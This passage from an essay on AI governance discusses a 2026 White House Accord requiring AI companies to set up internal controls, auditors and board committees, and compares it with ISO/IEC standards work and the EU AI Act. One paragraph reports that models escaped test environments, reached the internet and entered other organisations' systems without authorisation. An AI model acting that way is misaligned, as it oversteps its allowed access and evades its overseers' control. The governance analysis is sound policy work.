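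Neither law would help the applicant in 140th place, because an unfair ranking is not a catastrophe as these laws define it. But they do show that a quick procedure can be open. Elected legislators wrote both laws and voted on them in public, which gives them a better claim than an expert committee to settle questions of value. The legislators left most of the technical questions to the developers.

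### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text describes four layers of checks:

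- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

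The part about unintended access followed several incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. A committee that opened a project in response would normally take years to publish a standard.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for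 completing an audit.

The companies will apparently write the standards themselves. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls" and names no outside author. Under the Accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that four developers founded in 2023. The Forum would be a natural place to agree on a common text, but nobody has announced that it will write one, so each of the six companies could have a different minimum standard in January.

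Government officials may still influence the result. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February, twelve days after the companies' standards are due. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its October meeting.

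The argument for letting the companies write the first version is that they know how their models escaped from test environments and can change an internal rule in a week. But a company that writes its own minimum can set it at a level it already meets. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and it is due to hire one a month before the standards have to exist, so an auditor could agree to the job without knowing what the company will be measured against.

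Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is valid. ISO/IEC 42006 already has such rules for certifiers, and the companies could adopt them by January.

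Another quick model comes from the private sector, where the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC offer a conventional examination of a firm's controls together with certification of its AI agents under a scheme called AIUC-1. Desai notes that the package includes technical tests every quarter. Quarterly testing suits software that changes every few months far better than a standard reviewed every five years.

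The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms similarly. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, which may matter a good deal to firms that depend on federal contracts and export licences.

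### Speeding up the formal route

ISO and IEC have tried to work faster, but they have limited room to do so. Their new 36-month limit stops projects from running on indefinitely, but it also replaced shorter tracks. Even a technical specification, which needs one fewer round of voting, can take the full 36 months to reach a final draft.

A standard already finished elsewhere can move much faster, because ISO and IEC let certain members and partner organisations submit it directly to the enquiry vote. SPDX, a format for listing software components, became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021 through a similar procedure in JTC 1, but the SPDX project had by then worked on it for about a decade. The faster procedure works when the people who will use a standard have already agreed on it, so it would suit a mature agent protocol better than a disputed rule about acceptable risk.

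Committees can also use AI. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) describes the second version of ISO and IEC's guidance to their committees. The guidance sets out acceptable uses for tools that experts choose themselves, tools that a national body licenses, and tools that ISO and IEC license. It also clarifies the responsibilities of committee officers and experts, and covers intellectual property, data protection and confidentiality. For example, an expert who pastes an unpublished draft into a public chatbot may be disclosing other people's text.

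AI can save only part of the time it takes to develop a standard. The terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 took 248 weeks, of which the formal steps account for only about 44. If AI had halved the other 204, the standard would still have taken 146 weeks, or nearly three years. Even that estimate is optimistic, because some of those 204 weeks went on disagreements and waiting for meetings. The committee already had five definitions of AI, for example, so using a language model to draft a sixth would not have helped.

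AI could even slow a committee down, because a company can now generate hundreds of plausible comments in an afternoon, and each needs a response. A national body with a single expert could use the same tools to work through a hundred-page draft in a foreign language, which might help participation more than speed.

### Whether a frontier standard is under way

Article 40 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for general-purpose models. The ten subjects in the Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC all concern high-risk systems. No request appears to have followed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The code of practice is therefore likely to remain, for years, the main way to show compliance.

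ISO/IEC does not appear to have begun a standard for frontier models. Its closest projects include the testing specification 42119-8 and the joint proposal on generative AI risks that China announced in November 2026. Each covers part of the subject, but neither is a standard for deciding whether a developer may safely train or release a more capable model.

This gap leaves the American laws with no obvious standard to refer to. If SC 42 published a frontier standard, each large developer in California would have to describe how it approached incorporating that standard. A developer could reject it, but would have to explain why in public. The California law, which legislators passed in nine months, could therefore give force to an international standard that was developed slowly.

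### Speed against reach

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case for the slower route of working through international standards bodies. These bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and firms had borne significant costs to meet environmental standards. Cihon argued that standards bodies could also spread safe practices in AI research, because buyers, governments and trade rules would press firms in different countries to follow voluntary standards. Working on standards together might also build trust between rival states and laboratories. But he found that existing projects focused mainly on market efficiency and ethics, and that leading AI laboratories were largely absent. He advised the laboratories to take part while also developing their own standards.

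Part of the argument has held up. India and 34 European countries have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which no code or accord can match, and American and Chinese experts still draft standards together in SC 42. By contrast, no Chinese company signed the White House Accord. A text that binds only one side does little to reduce the worry that a developer will skip safety work because a foreign competitor does.

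However, the laboratories have mostly put their effort into the parallel standards. Whether this vindicates Cihon depends on whether the international bodies later take up those texts. The zero drafts are an attempt to make that happen, but the Accord has no provision for it.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp wrote in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a central body can be efficient and politically powerful, but may also respond slowly and fail to adapt. With many separate bodies, companies can go to whichever has the weakest requirements. Both problems have since appeared. SC 42 took years to define its terms, and a developer today can cite NIST's framework, the European code or its own internal standard, depending on who is asking.

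A different objection is that faster committees would not know what to write. Pouget argued in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist* (2023) that the technical knowledge for such standards was still missing. The quick instruments support this view. They did not have to win a vote of 35 national bodies, but they still lacked the measurements to set a pass mark for a dangerous capability and left the thresholds to developers, much as SC 42 does.

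Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) proposes that government institutes that test models provide that expertise. It compares three groups that could do the work: the governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group that also includes China, and one open to all countries. The groups could work in parallel. A small group of institutes could agree on a test within months and revise it as models change, and a wider group could adopt the parts that last. However, countries outside the small group would again receive a nearly finished text.

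Whether speed or consensus matters more probably depends on the clause. A test for whether a model can help build a weapon may be outdated within a year, so a small expert group that can revise it quickly has a clear advantage. Rules on auditors' independence, agents' record-keeping and firms' deadlines for answering complaints change much less when a new model appears. A committee can take three years to write those rules, and the people outside the industry whom they are meant to protect have more to gain from taking part.
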